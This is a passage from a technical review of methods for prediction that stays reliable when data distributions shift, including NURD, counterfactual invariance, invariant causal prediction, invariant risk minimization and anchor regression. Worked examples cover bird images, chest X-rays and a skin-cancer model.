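| Predictor | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −2 | a = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, ordinary training | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.36 | 8.84 |
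| Both features, balanced data | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Balancing alone prevents most of the damage here. The balanced predictor does worse than using no features only under an extreme reversal, and the sum outperforms it only when a is below about −0.4 or above 7.9. If x₁ and x₂ were equally noisy, the balanced predictor would weight them equally and the nuisance would cancel by itself. The second step of NURD therefore protects against large shifts in data where the outcome and nuisance are hard to separate.

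In that second step, distillation, a network learns a representation r(x) of the features. Puli and colleagues call a representation uncorrelating if, in the balanced data, the nuisance adds no information about the outcome once r(x) is known. The sum x₁ + x₂ is uncorrelating, unlike the pair of separate features.

A representation that contains only the background also qualifies, although it is useless. In the balanced data it has no relation to the outcome, and learning more about the background doesn't change that. Puli and colleagues found that training can get stuck on such representations. They therefore impose a stricter condition, that the outcome and the representation are jointly independent of the nuisance. On the balanced data, the network maximizes

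$$\mathbb{E}\,\log p(y \mid r(x)) \;-\; \lambda\, I\big([y, r(x)];\, z\big).$$

The first term is higher when the model assigns more probability to the correct outcomes. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, on the mutual information between the nuisance and the pair formed by the outcome and the representation. This mutual information is zero exactly when the nuisance is independent of that pair. A second network, the critic, is used to estimate the penalty by learning to distinguish real combinations of outcome, representation and nuisance from combinations in which the nuisance comes from a different example. If the critic does no better than chance, the estimated penalty is zero.

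The finished model does not need the nuisance as an input. NURD can also handle a nuisance as detailed as a strip of pixels. By contrast, group-robust training minimizes the error on the worst combination of outcome and nuisance, so a nuisance this detailed would put nearly every picture in its own group.

### The guarantee and its proof

Puli and colleagues prove that, for every member of the family, predicting from any uncorrelating representation is at least as good as ignoring the features and giving every case the overall outcome frequencies p(y). They measure prediction quality by expected log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual outcome.

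The proof begins in the balanced data. Because the representation is uncorrelating, adding z to it does not change the prediction. Because y and z are independent there, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p_{\perp}(y \mid r)}{p(y)} = \frac{p(r \mid y, z)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, p(r \mid y', z)}.$$

The right side contains only factors that all members of the family share. The advantage over predicting without features is the average logarithm of this ratio in the target. For any fixed y and z, averaging the logarithm over r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions in the numerator and denominator. This measure of how much two distributions differ is never negative. The advantage is the average of these divergences over y and z, weighted by the target's frequencies, so it cannot be negative even though those frequencies are unknown.

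Doing no worse than a model with no features is a low standard, since even a constant representation meets it. A second theorem gives a condition under which one representation is best. Suppose one uncorrelating representation makes all the others redundant, meaning they add nothing about the outcome once it and the nuisance are known. That representation then has the highest log-likelihood among them in every member of the family. It also carries the most information about the outcome in the balanced data, so the modeler can look for it without data from the target environment. Puli and colleagues give the example of telling cows from penguins, where the number of legs would be enough because the rest of the body adds no further information.

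The first theorem does not guarantee accuracy, the share of correct answers. If the stricter condition that NURD's penalty encourages holds exactly, the representation has the same distribution for a given outcome whatever the nuisance's value, so accuracy is the same in every member of the family. But the weights are estimates and the penalty only reduces the dependence, so neither guarantee applies exactly to a trained network. In Puli and colleagues' experiments, the reweighting version was always more accurate than ordinary training after the shift.

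### Independence outright or within each outcome

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, begin with individual cases instead of distributions. Their starting point is the stress test, in which someone changes an irrelevant part of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, a model that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful might change its answer when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Let X(z) be the features that a case would have had if the nuisance had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

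$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values z and z′.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each case, so nobody can check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in observed data. The right condition depends on whether the outcome causes the features or the reverse.

Prediction is anticausal when the outcome causes the features. For example, a reviewer's star rating of a film shapes the text of the review, and a model may have to predict the rating from that text. The film's genre, the nuisance, also affects the text. An invariant predictor uses only the parts of the text that genre does not affect. Its predictions can still be related to genre because they follow the rating, and fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror. This relationship disappears among reviews with the same rating,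 so the predictions should be independent of the nuisance within each outcome class.

Prediction is causal if the features produce the outcome, as when readers vote on a review after reading it. Suppose the nuisance is the reviewer's sentiment, and the type of product affects both sentiment and votes. The number of votes is then a common effect of the text and the product type. The path from the relevant text to sentiment is closed unless we condition on votes, for example by comparing reviews with the same number of votes. The predictions should therefore be unconditionally independent of sentiment.

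The condition changes again if both votes and sentiment affect which reviews enter the dataset. Selection is then a common effect of the two, and the dataset conditions on it. Holding the votes fixed closes the path that selection opened.

| How the data arose | An invariant predictor is independent of the nuisance |
|---|---|
| The outcome produces the features | within each outcome class |
| The features produce the outcome, which shares a hidden cause with the nuisance | outright |
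| The features produce the outcome, and selection depends on outcome and nuisance | within each outcome class |

The second row assumes no selection. The third assumes no hidden common cause and a "purely spurious" relation, which means that the parts of the features that the nuisance affects give no further information about the outcome once the nuisance and the other parts are known. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes another mechanism, in which the label generates the nuisance and the nuisance affects the text. Conditioning on the outcome closes the path in that case too.

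Imposing the wrong condition can rule out good predictors. In the unweighted bird pictures, a perfect classifier gives the label "waterbird" to 90% of the pictures with water backgrounds but only 10% of those with land. Its predictions are independent of the background within each class, but not outright. To meet the outright condition, a classifier must use the label "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds, and so gets at least 40% of the pictures wrong.

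Veitch and colleagues saw related effects in BERT, a language model that they trained further on Amazon reviews. In one anticausal task, where the rating shapes the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a signal related to the rating. With a penalty for dependence within each class, reversing the signal changed 1.4% of the predicted labels, while the best result with the outright penalty was 2.8%. The outright penalty could also make predictions stable, but only with a large loss of accuracy. In another anticausal task, the model predicted from a review whether the product was clothing, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The outright penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than it was with no penalty.

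Makar and colleagues avoid the conflict in anticausal problems by first balancing the data with weights P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where v is the nuisance. These weights equal NURD's p(y)/p(y|v). In the balanced data the birds are independent of the backgrounds, so a perfect classifier satisfies the outright condition as well. To enforce this condition, they penalize the maximum mean discrepancy between the representations at the two values of the nuisance. It compares the averages of a large class of functions under the two distributions and is zero only if the distributions are the same.

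Their theory assumes that the outcome affects the features through a quantity that can be fully recovered from those features, whatever the nuisance. The mixed example above does not satisfy this assumption. When the assumption holds, weighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, and the penalty reduces random error in smaller samples. In their experiments with bird images, the penalty helped even when backgrounds and birds were already independent in the training data.

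Makar and colleagues also tested the combination on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. They left out healthy women until 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of the women and half of the men had pneumonia. Each score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random healthy one, averaged over five runs.

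| Training method | Relation unchanged | Relation shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outright penalty, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each class, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and outright penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The two unweighted penalties gave stable but mediocre scores. Theory predicts this for the outright penalty, which conflicts with how the data arose. The penalty within each class is the correct one for this graph, yet it did no better. Makar and colleagues suspect that it is hard to estimate because each small batch of training examples has to be divided further by outcome. A correct causal graph therefore does not guarantee a good result if the condition it implies is hard to enforce.

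Even perfectly enforcing these conditions would not guarantee invariance in every case, because, as Veitch and colleagues stress, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They concern distributions, so changes in individual predictions can cancel out. They can also hold for a predictor that depends on the nuisance, for instance if the graph omits a common cause of the nuisance and the features.

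### A second, unnamed nuisance

All these methods protect only against the nuisance that the modeler names. Suppose that 95% of the waterbird pictures and 5% of the landbird pictures carry one photographer's watermark, whatever the background. Balancing the backgrounds leaves these percentages unchanged. The watermark also passes NURD's independence condition, because it has no relation to the background among birds of the same kind. NURD would therefore keep the watermark as a useful feature, and the model would fail wherever that photographer had taken pictures of landbirds instead.

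A broad choice of nuisance reduces this risk. In their X-ray experiment, Puli and colleagues used the edge of each image, outside the lungs, as the nuisance. Differences between scanners affect the whole image, so the edge can reflect several unrecorded factors. This choice does not protect against factors that have no effect on the edge.

Researchers have also tried to find unnamed nuisances automatically. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by examples of different classes that the model assigns to one class, then retrains the model to rely less on those features. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text data for attributes related to the label, then tests which of them the classifier uses. However, it defines a spurious correlation as covering any attribute whose presence changes the frequency of a label, which would include genuine features such as horns in pictures of cows. Someone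 still has to judge which attributes have a relation to the outcome that is likely to change. Makar and colleagues reach the same conclusion about exploratory tools in general.

### A nuisance that affects the outcome

Age is related to many diseases because it contributes to them. Suppose that in every hospital 10% of younger and 40% of older patients have a certain disease, and that half the patients in the source are older. A scan shows a sign that is three times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. With this sign, the probability of disease is 25% for a younger patient and 67% for an older one. A model that ignores age gives both patients 50%. This makes it less accurate with no benefit, because the relationship between age and the disease is the same in every hospital.

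Such a case also lies outside the nuisance-varying family, because p(y) is not fixed. If 80% of patients in the target are older, the disease frequency is 34% instead of 25%. Correcting the overall frequency would not restore the difference between the age groups. The stable-blanket recipe, by contrast, would keep a cause like age.

A nuisance can also affect the outcome through the features. Veitch and colleagues give the example of enthusiastic reviewers, who may write longer and more detailed reviews that readers find more helpful. A counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore the extra detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail makes reviews more helpful in every environment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor therefore does not always have the lowest worst-case error.

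Requiring strict independence can reduce accuracy even if the nuisance has no effect on the outcome. Puli and colleagues construct a case like that of a sensor that is right 90% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night. The outcomes are equally frequent, and half the readings come from each period. A model given the reading and the time of day can be right 70% of the time. Under strict independence, the representation must have the same relation to the outcome by day and by night. Because there is no relation at night, there can be none by day, and accuracy falls to 50%. The weaker uncorrelating condition allows the 70% model, but the penalty NURD uses in practice does not.

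*Meta Learning Not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) extends NURD to families of related tasks and mentions age as a common nuisance in predicting the course of a disease. In its causal graph, however, the nuisance depends on the outcome, so the method does not solve the problem of age as a cause of the outcome. In simulations, giving the model extra knowledge about a task improved its predictions in the source environment but made them worse after the relation between nuisance and outcome changed. McConnell's explanation is that the knowledge also helped the model estimate the nuisance more precisely. When training also removed the nuisance, the same knowledge improved predictions in both settings.

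### Missing combinations and imperfect labels

If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, no weighting can balance the data, because there are no cows on sand to weight. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background then fit equally well. Makar et al. and Puli et al. exclude this case by assumption. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), which studies the generation of matching audio and video, proves that the correct solution is not identifiable when the confounding is perfect. In its simulations, longer training moved the model toward the correct solution when the confounding strength was at most 0.95, but made it depend more on the shortcut when the strength was 1.

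Rare combinations cause problems, as well as missing ones. If 99% of the 1,000 bird pictures had matching backgrounds, only ten would show a bird on the wrong background, and each of those would have a weight of 50. The effective sample size would be about 40. A large network could memorize the ten pictures without learning anything general about birds.

Modelers often have to use a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for the nuisance, and a proxy can also contain information the model should use. If a duck's wing extends into the edge of the picture, penalizing dependence on the edge discourages the network from using what the wing reveals about the bird. Puli and colleagues chose the region outside the lungs because it has no physiological signs of pneumonia, so their method depends on medical judgment as well as on the algorithm.

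A proxy can also contain too little information about the nuisance. Suppose that the true background matches the bird in 90% of the pictures, but 10% of the background labels are wrong, at random. The labels then match the birds in 82% of the pictures, so weights based on them are 0.61 for matches and 2.78 for mismatches. These weights make the birds independent of the labels, but the true background still matches the bird in 74% of the weighted data, so the model can still use it.

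## Finding stable predictors by comparing several environments

All the methods so far need someone to say in advance what may change. A modeler with records from five hospitals can instead check which relations are the same in all five and rely on those.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It assumes that some set S* of features satisfies

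$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*},\, \varepsilon^e), \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*},$$

in every environment e, with the same function g and the same distribution of the noise ε throughout. The features themselves may have any distribution in any environment. For most of their results, Peters and colleagues take g to be linear.

They prove that in a linear causal model the direct causes of the outcome form a set of stable predictors, provided that no environment changes the outcome's own mechanism and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. Two hospitals with different patients but the same disease biology meet the first condition, unless they diagnose the disease by different criteria, which changes how the recorded diagnosis is produced.

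An indirect cause of an outcome is not necessarily a stable predictor of it. If smoking affects breathlessness only through bronchitis, and smokers in one region develop bronchitis more often, then the relation between smoking and breathlessness differs between regions, while the relation between bronchitis and breathlessness stays the same.

ICP has three steps:

1. List every subset of the features, including the empty set and the full set.
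2. For each subset, test whether the outcome has the same relation to it in all environments.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset that passes.

The test in step 2 can be simple. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) describes ICP as applying a t-test and an F-test to the residuals, the errors left over by a fitted regression, to check whether they have the same mean and variance in each environment. The environment labels only divide the data into blocks, so the modeler does not need to know which variables differ between environments. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee holds even if the division is misspecified.

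Step 3 is needed because several subsets can pass. In the extreme case of identical environments and Gaussian data, all of them do. The modeler cannot tell which passing subset is S*, but S* is among them unless its own test went wrong. A feature that belongs to every passing subset must therefore belong to S*. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

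where Ŝ is the reported set. Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, give the guarantee in this form. It needs no correction for the number of subsets, because it depends on only one of the tests, the one for S*. If ICP wrongly accepts some other subset, the intersection can only shrink.

### Two sources that differ in one cause

The method can still miss true causes, despite its guarantee against false ones. Kostin and colleagues show this in their skin-cancer model, in which cancer Y is the sum of two causes, X₁ and X₂, plus noise, and X₃ and X₄ are symptoms. Suppose the mean of X₁ is higher by m in one source than in the other, and the sources are otherwise the same. If we fit a linear regression of Y on any set of features separately in each source, the two regressions have the same slopes and can differ only in their intercepts.

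| Features | Gap between the two intercepts |
|---|---|
| None | m |
| X₂ | m |
| X₂ and one symptom | m/3 |
| One symptom | m/4 |
| X₂, X₃, X₄ | m/5 |
| X₃, X₄ | m/7 |
| Any set with X₁ | 0 |

With unlimited data, the eight sets that contain X₁ pass and the other eight fail. X₁ is the only feature common to all the passing sets, so ICP returns X₁ alone, which correctly identifies the only cause among the features. But predicting from X₁ alone gives a target error of 2 + t², the worst in the earlier table, because X₂ also shifts in the target. The two sources contain no evidence that X₂ can shift.

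The same table helps explain why ICP often returns nothing. Suppose m is 1 and each source has 100 patients. The gap for the two symptoms is 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.1, so a test at the 5% level misses it about two times in three. If the set of both symptoms passes, the intersection is empty, because that set shares no member with the set that contains only X₁. With 1,000 patients in each source the test would rarely miss the gap, but real problems have more features, and so many more sets that could pass by mistake.

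Kostin and colleagues note that the result can also be empty or very small when the sources are too similar or when the outcome and the features have hidden common causes. In their test on gene-expression data, which had many unobserved factors, no set passed. If ICP's assumptions hold, S* should pass, so a complete failure suggests that one of those assumptions is wrong.

### How different the sources must be

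How many sources would have been enough in the skin-cancer model? Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, answers this question in general by describing exactly which sets pass when there is no sampling error. Sets that contain all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects, direct or indirect, always pass if the outcome's mechanism is the same everywhere. These are the only sets that pass if the environments meet two further conditions:

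- *parent activation*: for every set that lacks a direct cause, the relation to the outcome differs between some pair of environments;
- *descendant activation*: the same is true of every set that contains an effect of the outcome.

The set of direct causes is then the unique minimal invariant set, meaning that it passes and every other passing set contains it. Earlier work often combined the two conditions into a single requirement that environments be "sufficiently diverse". Patel separates them because each can fail without the other, with different consequences. Without parent activation, sets that omit causes pass, and the intersection loses those causes. Without descendant activation, sets that contain symptoms also pass.

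The two sources above fail on both counts. Suppose the modeler adds sources in which X₂ and X₃ also shift, each on its own. Then only two sets pass, the two causes alone and the two causes with X₄. ICP returns their intersection, the two causes, which gives a target error of 1 for any size of shift. Including X₄ would reduce the error to 1/2. A modeler who wants predictions rather than a list of causes may therefore prefer the most accurate passing set, but this relies on X₄ keeping the same mechanism in the target as in the sources. With only the original two sources, the most accurate passing set contains all four features, and its error grows with the shift.

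Adding sources does not help if their differences cancel out. If X₁ is higher by m and X₂ is lower by m in the second source, cancer has the same distribution in both sources. The empty set then passes the invariance test, so ICP returns no predictors. Patel points out that we cannot rule out such cancellations from the causal graph alone.

Patel also examined how reliable the tests are in practice. The tests compare entire conditional distributions, so they need no linear model. In simulations with eight features and 1,000 observations, the theory correctly predicted which sets would pass every time. But in a separate check of error rates, two natural test designs wrongly rejected an invariant set 49.3% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The design Patel chose came closer to 5% but still rejected too often. ICP's guarantee depends on the test rarely rejecting the true causes.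 If the test rejects them half the time, a reported feature may well not be a cause.

Such comparisons also require the environments to overlap. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, there is no age at which to compare them. Patel notes that invariance is meaningful only for feature values that the environments share.

### Invariant risk minimization

Like graph pruning, ICP selects among existing features, so it does not suit images. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to extend the idea to such data. IRM learns a representation Φ of the features, together with a rule w that turns the representation into a prediction. The ideal version solves

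$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

where R^e is the average error in environment e. The constraint requires one rule to be the best possible rule in every environment, given the representation. A representation of the pasture fails if pasture indicates a cow more strongly in one country than in another, because the best rule then differs between them. A representation of the animal's shape passes if a given shape indicates a cow equally strongly in both.

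This is hard to compute, since each candidate representation would require a separate search for the best rule in every environment. The practical version lets Φ produce the prediction itself and reduces w to a single number that multiplies it, fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The derivative shows whether making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions brings no immediate gain in any of them. The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the derivative toward zero. The usual gradient methods can train a neural network to minimize the whole expression, so IRM works with images and text.

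In 2021, Rosenfeld and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues each raised theoretical objections to IRM. Zhang and colleagues cite Kamath and colleagues for the point that IRM does not generally recover the causes of an outcome, even in linear problems. They add that its practical version can be sensitive to starting values and settings. Patel summarizes the literature as showing that the penalty need not capture the intended invariance, that IRM performs worse outside the conditions it assumes, and that its gains over ordinary training often fail to replicate.

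One difficulty is the number of environments. Fu and Jiang state that IRM requires at least as many environments as there are variables. A small invented example shows why a few environments may not be enough. Let the outcome y have variance 1, and let

$$x = y + \text{noise}, \qquad z_1 = a_1 y + \text{noise}, \qquad z_2 = a_2 y + \text{noise},$$

where each noise term is independent with variance 1. The relation of x to the outcome is stable, but a₁ and a₂ change between environments. They are 1 and 2 in one source, and 2 and 1 in the other. Each of the z features is visibly unstable, but their sum is not, because

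$$z_1 + z_2 = 3y + \text{noise}$$

in both sources. A representation made of x and this sum satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. It also gives the same predictions as ordinary training on the pooled data, so IRM changes nothing. The error is 0.15 in both sources. In a target where a₁ and a₂ are both −1, it is 1.84, compared with 0.50 for a model that uses only x and 1.00 for one that uses no features.

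A third source with a₁ = a₂ = 1 would reveal that the sum is unstable, because the sum would equal 2y plus noise there. But with ten unstable features, ruling out every such combination generally takes eleven sources. IRM can make this mistake because it can build new features, including misleading ones like the sum. ICP would not, because it tests the two features as a set, and the best weights on them differ between the sources.

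Another weakness is that IRM compares less than ICP does. Patel notes that the condition underlying IRM concerns only the average outcome for given features, whereas ICP compares the whole distribution. Change the example so that there is only one unstable feature, z = ay + noise, and both x and z have noise with variance 2. Let a be 1 in one source and 2 in the other. The best linear prediction from z is z/3 in both sources, since

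$$\frac{a}{a^2 + 2} = \frac{1}{3} \quad \text{for } a = 1 \text{ and for } a = 2.$$

IRM therefore accepts z, although the error of the prediction from z is 0.67 in one source and 0.33 in the other. It selects z over the stable feature x, which has an error of 0.67 in both, because z has the lower average error. (The mixture x/3 + z/9 also passes and has the same average error as z.) If a is −1 in the target, the prediction from z has an error of 2.00, twice the error of predicting with no features. Given enough data, ICP's variance test would reject z.

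The practical penalty may also have little effect on a large network that fits its training data very closely, even when λ is large. Suppose a network gives the correct label of every training picture a probability of 99.995%. With the usual logarithmic loss, the derivative in the penalty is then only about 0.0005 in every environment, and the penalty squares it. The penalty is therefore tiny whether the network recognized the animals, used the backgrounds or memorized the pictures.

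IRM would fail on the skin-cancer model even without these problems. The full set of features has the same relation to cancer in the two sources that differ only in X₁, so the constraint rules nothing out. Kostin and colleagues note that IRM then gives the same result as the ordinary model, whose target error is 1/3 + t²/9. For the shifts in the earlier table, this error is lower than ICP's, but it also has no upper bound.

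### Protection against shifts of limited size

ICP and IRM look for relations that do not change at all, although an unstable feature can be worth using when shifts are small. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, lets the modeler choose a point between ordinary training and complete stability. An anchor is a recorded variable that drives the shifts. In the simplest case it is the environment's label. The method minimizes

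$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^2\big] + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big],$$

where r is the prediction error of a linear model, A is the anchor, and κ is a number that the modeler chooses. (The usual notation has γ = κ + 1.) The second term is large when the model's predictions are too high on average in some environments and too low in others. Setting κ to zero gives ordinary least squares, and larger values push the average error in each environment toward zero.

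The skin-cancer model illustrates the compromise when the two sources differ only in the symptom X₃, which is shifted down by 1 from the midpoint in one source and up by 1 in the other. The best predictor is still a weighted average of three estimates of Y: the sum of the causes, X₃, and X₄. With the penalty, the weight on X₃ is 1/(5 + 2κ). In the table, t is the shift of X₃ from the midpoint in the target.

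| Predictor | Weight on X₃ | t = 0 | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, κ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| Anchor regression, κ = 3 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Only causes and X₄, κ → ∞ | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With κ = 3, anchor regression minimizes the worst-case error for shifts up to twice as large as those in the sources, and in general the factor is √(1 + κ). At t = 2, anchor regression has a lower error than either extreme. Beyond the chosen range, the error still grows without limit, but much more slowly than with ordinary training.

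Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, object that anchor regression requires recorded anchors and assumes a linear model in which shifts add a fixed amount to the variables. An earlier version of their method, from 2025, required linear mechanisms and an undisturbed reference environment. The new version needs two environments with finite variances, either of which may be disturbed. The mechanisms behind the data may be nonlinear, but the predictor must be linear in its coefficients.

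Their method starts from the difference between the prediction errors in the two environments, considered as a function of the coefficients β. Let β* be coefficients at which this difference is stationary, meaning that small changes in them have no first-order effect on it. The penalty is

$$R_\Delta^{+}(\beta) = (\beta - \beta^*)^{\top} G_\Delta^{+}\, (\beta - \beta^*).$$

The matrix G_Δ⁺ records how the features' variances, covariances and means differ between the environments, with any negative eigenvalues made positive. Moving away from β* is therefore costly only in directions in which the environments differ. Berarducci and colleagues prove that

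$$\tfrac{1}{2} R_{+}(\beta) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} R_\Delta^{+}(\beta),$$

where R₊ is the sum of the two errors, equals the worst error over a specified class of future environments. The class contains the average of the two sources and everything that departs from it in the directions in which they differ, up to a limit that grows with γ. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares, and as γ grows the coefficients approach β*.

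These coefficients describe causal effects only under stronger conditions. The average outcome given its causes must be the same in both environments, and so must a certain relation between the features and the remaining noise. The environments must also differ in every direction, so that β* is unique. Berarducci and colleagues treat stable prediction and causal discovery as separate aims, and the weaker assumptions support only stable prediction.

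The guarantee still depends on which differences the sources contain. If they differ only in the mean of X₁, the ordinary skin-cancer model already makes the penalty zero, so the method returns that model however large γ is. Anchor regression also returns it however large κ is. The guarantee does not cover environments with a separate shift in X₃.

### Faster searches and more sensitive comparisons

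ICP's exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical, since thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Zhang and colleagues avoid testing every subset by asking, for each feature, how close to invariant a set can be without it. They define a score that is low for sets with nearly the same relation to the outcome in all environments. If even the lowest score among the sets without X₁ is clearly too high, then every invariant set contains X₁, and X₁ must be a cause, which is the same kind of conclusion that ICP draws from its intersection.

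Finding the lowest score is a convex mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which yes-or-no variables record which features are in the set. Standard branch-and-bound solvers can discard large groups of sets at once when a bound shows that none can improve on the best set found so far. They also give a limit on how far the current answer can be from the optimum. Some other methods avoid enumeration by using approximations that provide no such limit.

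Zhang and colleagues also require both the least-squares coefficients and the average squared error to be the same in every environment, rather than comparing only residuals. Suppose that Y equals X plus noise in one environment and −X plus noise in another, and that X has mean zero and the same variance in both. A regression on the pooled data has a slope of zero, and its residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment, so ICP's residual tests detect no difference. Separate regressions reveal the change because their slopes are 1 and −1. The requirement on squared error would also reject the feature z that misled IRM, because z's errors were 0.67 and 0.33. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, these tests found more of the true causes than ICP did while controlling false discoveries.

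However, a faster search cannot supply missing information. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, makes the general point that a computational improvement need not strengthen identification, which concerns what could be determined from unlimited data. For the two sources that differ only in X₁, an optimal solver would still return X₁, but in much less time.

Many methods that followed ICP compare only the average outcome, so they can miss a cause that acts mainly on extreme cases. A complication after surgery, for example, might barely change the average hospital stay but greatly lengthen the longest tenth of stays. Fu and Jiang's method looks for relations that are stable at a chosen quantile, such as the 90th percentile. It minimizes the usual error for that quantile plus a penalty, which is positive if any feature with a nonzero coefficient is still related,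 in some environment, to whether the outcome falls above or below its predicted quantile. The method tolerates outliers better than comparisons of averages do, and it can also detect features that are unstable only in the tails.

### Combining the comparison with knowledge of the target

Every method in this section learns only from the differences present in its sources. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, explain why this is dangerous in medicine. Suppose a developer has chest X-rays from several hospitals that use different scanners but position patients in the same way. A purely data-driven method may find a predictor that is stable across all of them. The developer will not know that the predictor is stable to changes in scanner but not in position, and it may fail without warning at a hospital that takes X-rays from the other side.

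A few labeled cases from the target can help discard unstable sets. Kostin and colleagues suggest keeping all the sets that pass, not just their intersection. In the skin-cancer model, the eight sets that contain X₁ include the best stable set, {X₁, X₂, X₄}. When the shift is large, predictors based on unstable sets make such large errors in the target that very few labeled cases are needed to identify them. In a simulation with only four or eight labeled target cases, the resulting predictor's error approached 1/2 for large shifts. For medium shifts, four cases were too few to discard the unstable sets reliably.

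Without target data, a method has to rely on causal knowledge. I-SPEC gets part of this knowledge from the source data and part from the modeler. Graph surgery, which replaces an unstable mechanism, needs a complete causal graph, and few people can draw one for dozens of clinical variables. Subbaswamy and Saria therefore learn as much of the graph as possible from the pooled source data. They add the environment label as a variable that no other variable can cause. An existing algorithm, FCI, then uses conditional independence tests to construct a partial ancestral graph. This graph allows for hidden common causes and has a circle at the end of an edge where the data do not determine whether there is an arrowhead.

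Variables that the environment's label may affect directly are candidates for the shift set. The modeler reviews them and declares the mechanisms whose changes the predictor must tolerate. These can include mechanisms that did not change among the sources but that the modeler expects might change in the target. The procedure then searches for a stable distribution as graph surgery does, but it accepts one only if the source data determine it in every graph consistent with the partial graph.

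Subbaswamy and Saria prove that, as with a full graph, this search covers everything a search for stable feature sets can find. The search assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Such extra independences can arise when influences cancel. The search also considers every subset of the features, so it has the same computational limits as ICP.

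In the skin-cancer model, the learned graph would link the environment's label to X₁ only. A clinician who knows that the target population differs in other ways could add X₂ and X₃ to the list. Even then, the graph would have a circle at X₂, because X₂ never varied between the sources and the data therefore cannot rule out a hidden factor that affects both X₂ and the cancer. Such a factor would make the set with X₁, X₂ and X₄ unstable, so the clinician would also have to rule out the factor.

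## What can be checked without target data

Before a model is used, a modeler with only source data can sometimes rule out a feature set but can never confirm that the chosen one is right.

### One source, two possible targets

In the skin-cancer model, the symptoms X₃ and X₄ each equal the outcome Y plus independent noise of variance 1, so they are statistically indistinguishable in the source data. Suppose the modeler believes that X₃ will shift and therefore predicts Y from the causes and X₄. If X₃ shifts by 3, the target error is 0.50. If X₄ shifts by 3 instead, the model averages an estimate from the causes with an estimate from X₄ that is too high by 3. The average is then too high by 1.5, and the error is 0.50 + 9/4 = 2.75.

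| Predictor | Error if X₃ shifts by 3 | Error if X₄ shifts by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and X₄ | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Causes and X₃ | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| All features | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Only the causes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The source data are identical in both columns, so any procedure that uses only those data, whether a statistical test or a neural network, must return the same predictor for both targets. The all-features model's predictions are 1 too high in both columns, so a modeler who knew the size and direction of the shift could subtract 1 and reduce the error to 0.33. But the modeler can't learn the size or direction from the source data either.

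Kostin and colleagues state that no amount of source data alone can determine whether a feature set is invariant between source and target. For example, even if X₃ varied among ten source hospitals and X₄ did not, the target hospital might still record X₄ differently.

Even a correct graph with correct marks is not always enough to identify the most accurate predictor, because the sizes of the shifts also matter. Kostin and colleagues construct a model in which a disease causes every feature and any feature may shift. Each subset of features gives the lowest error in some target, namely one where all the other features shift a lot. With ten features, there are 1,024 candidate subsets.

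### What each check can refute

Five kinds of check are available before any target data arrive.

| Check | What a failure counts against | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independences implied by the graph | the arrows in the graph | other graphs with the same independences, and all the marks |
| Agreement between source environments | the stability of a feature set | shifts that did not occur among the sources |
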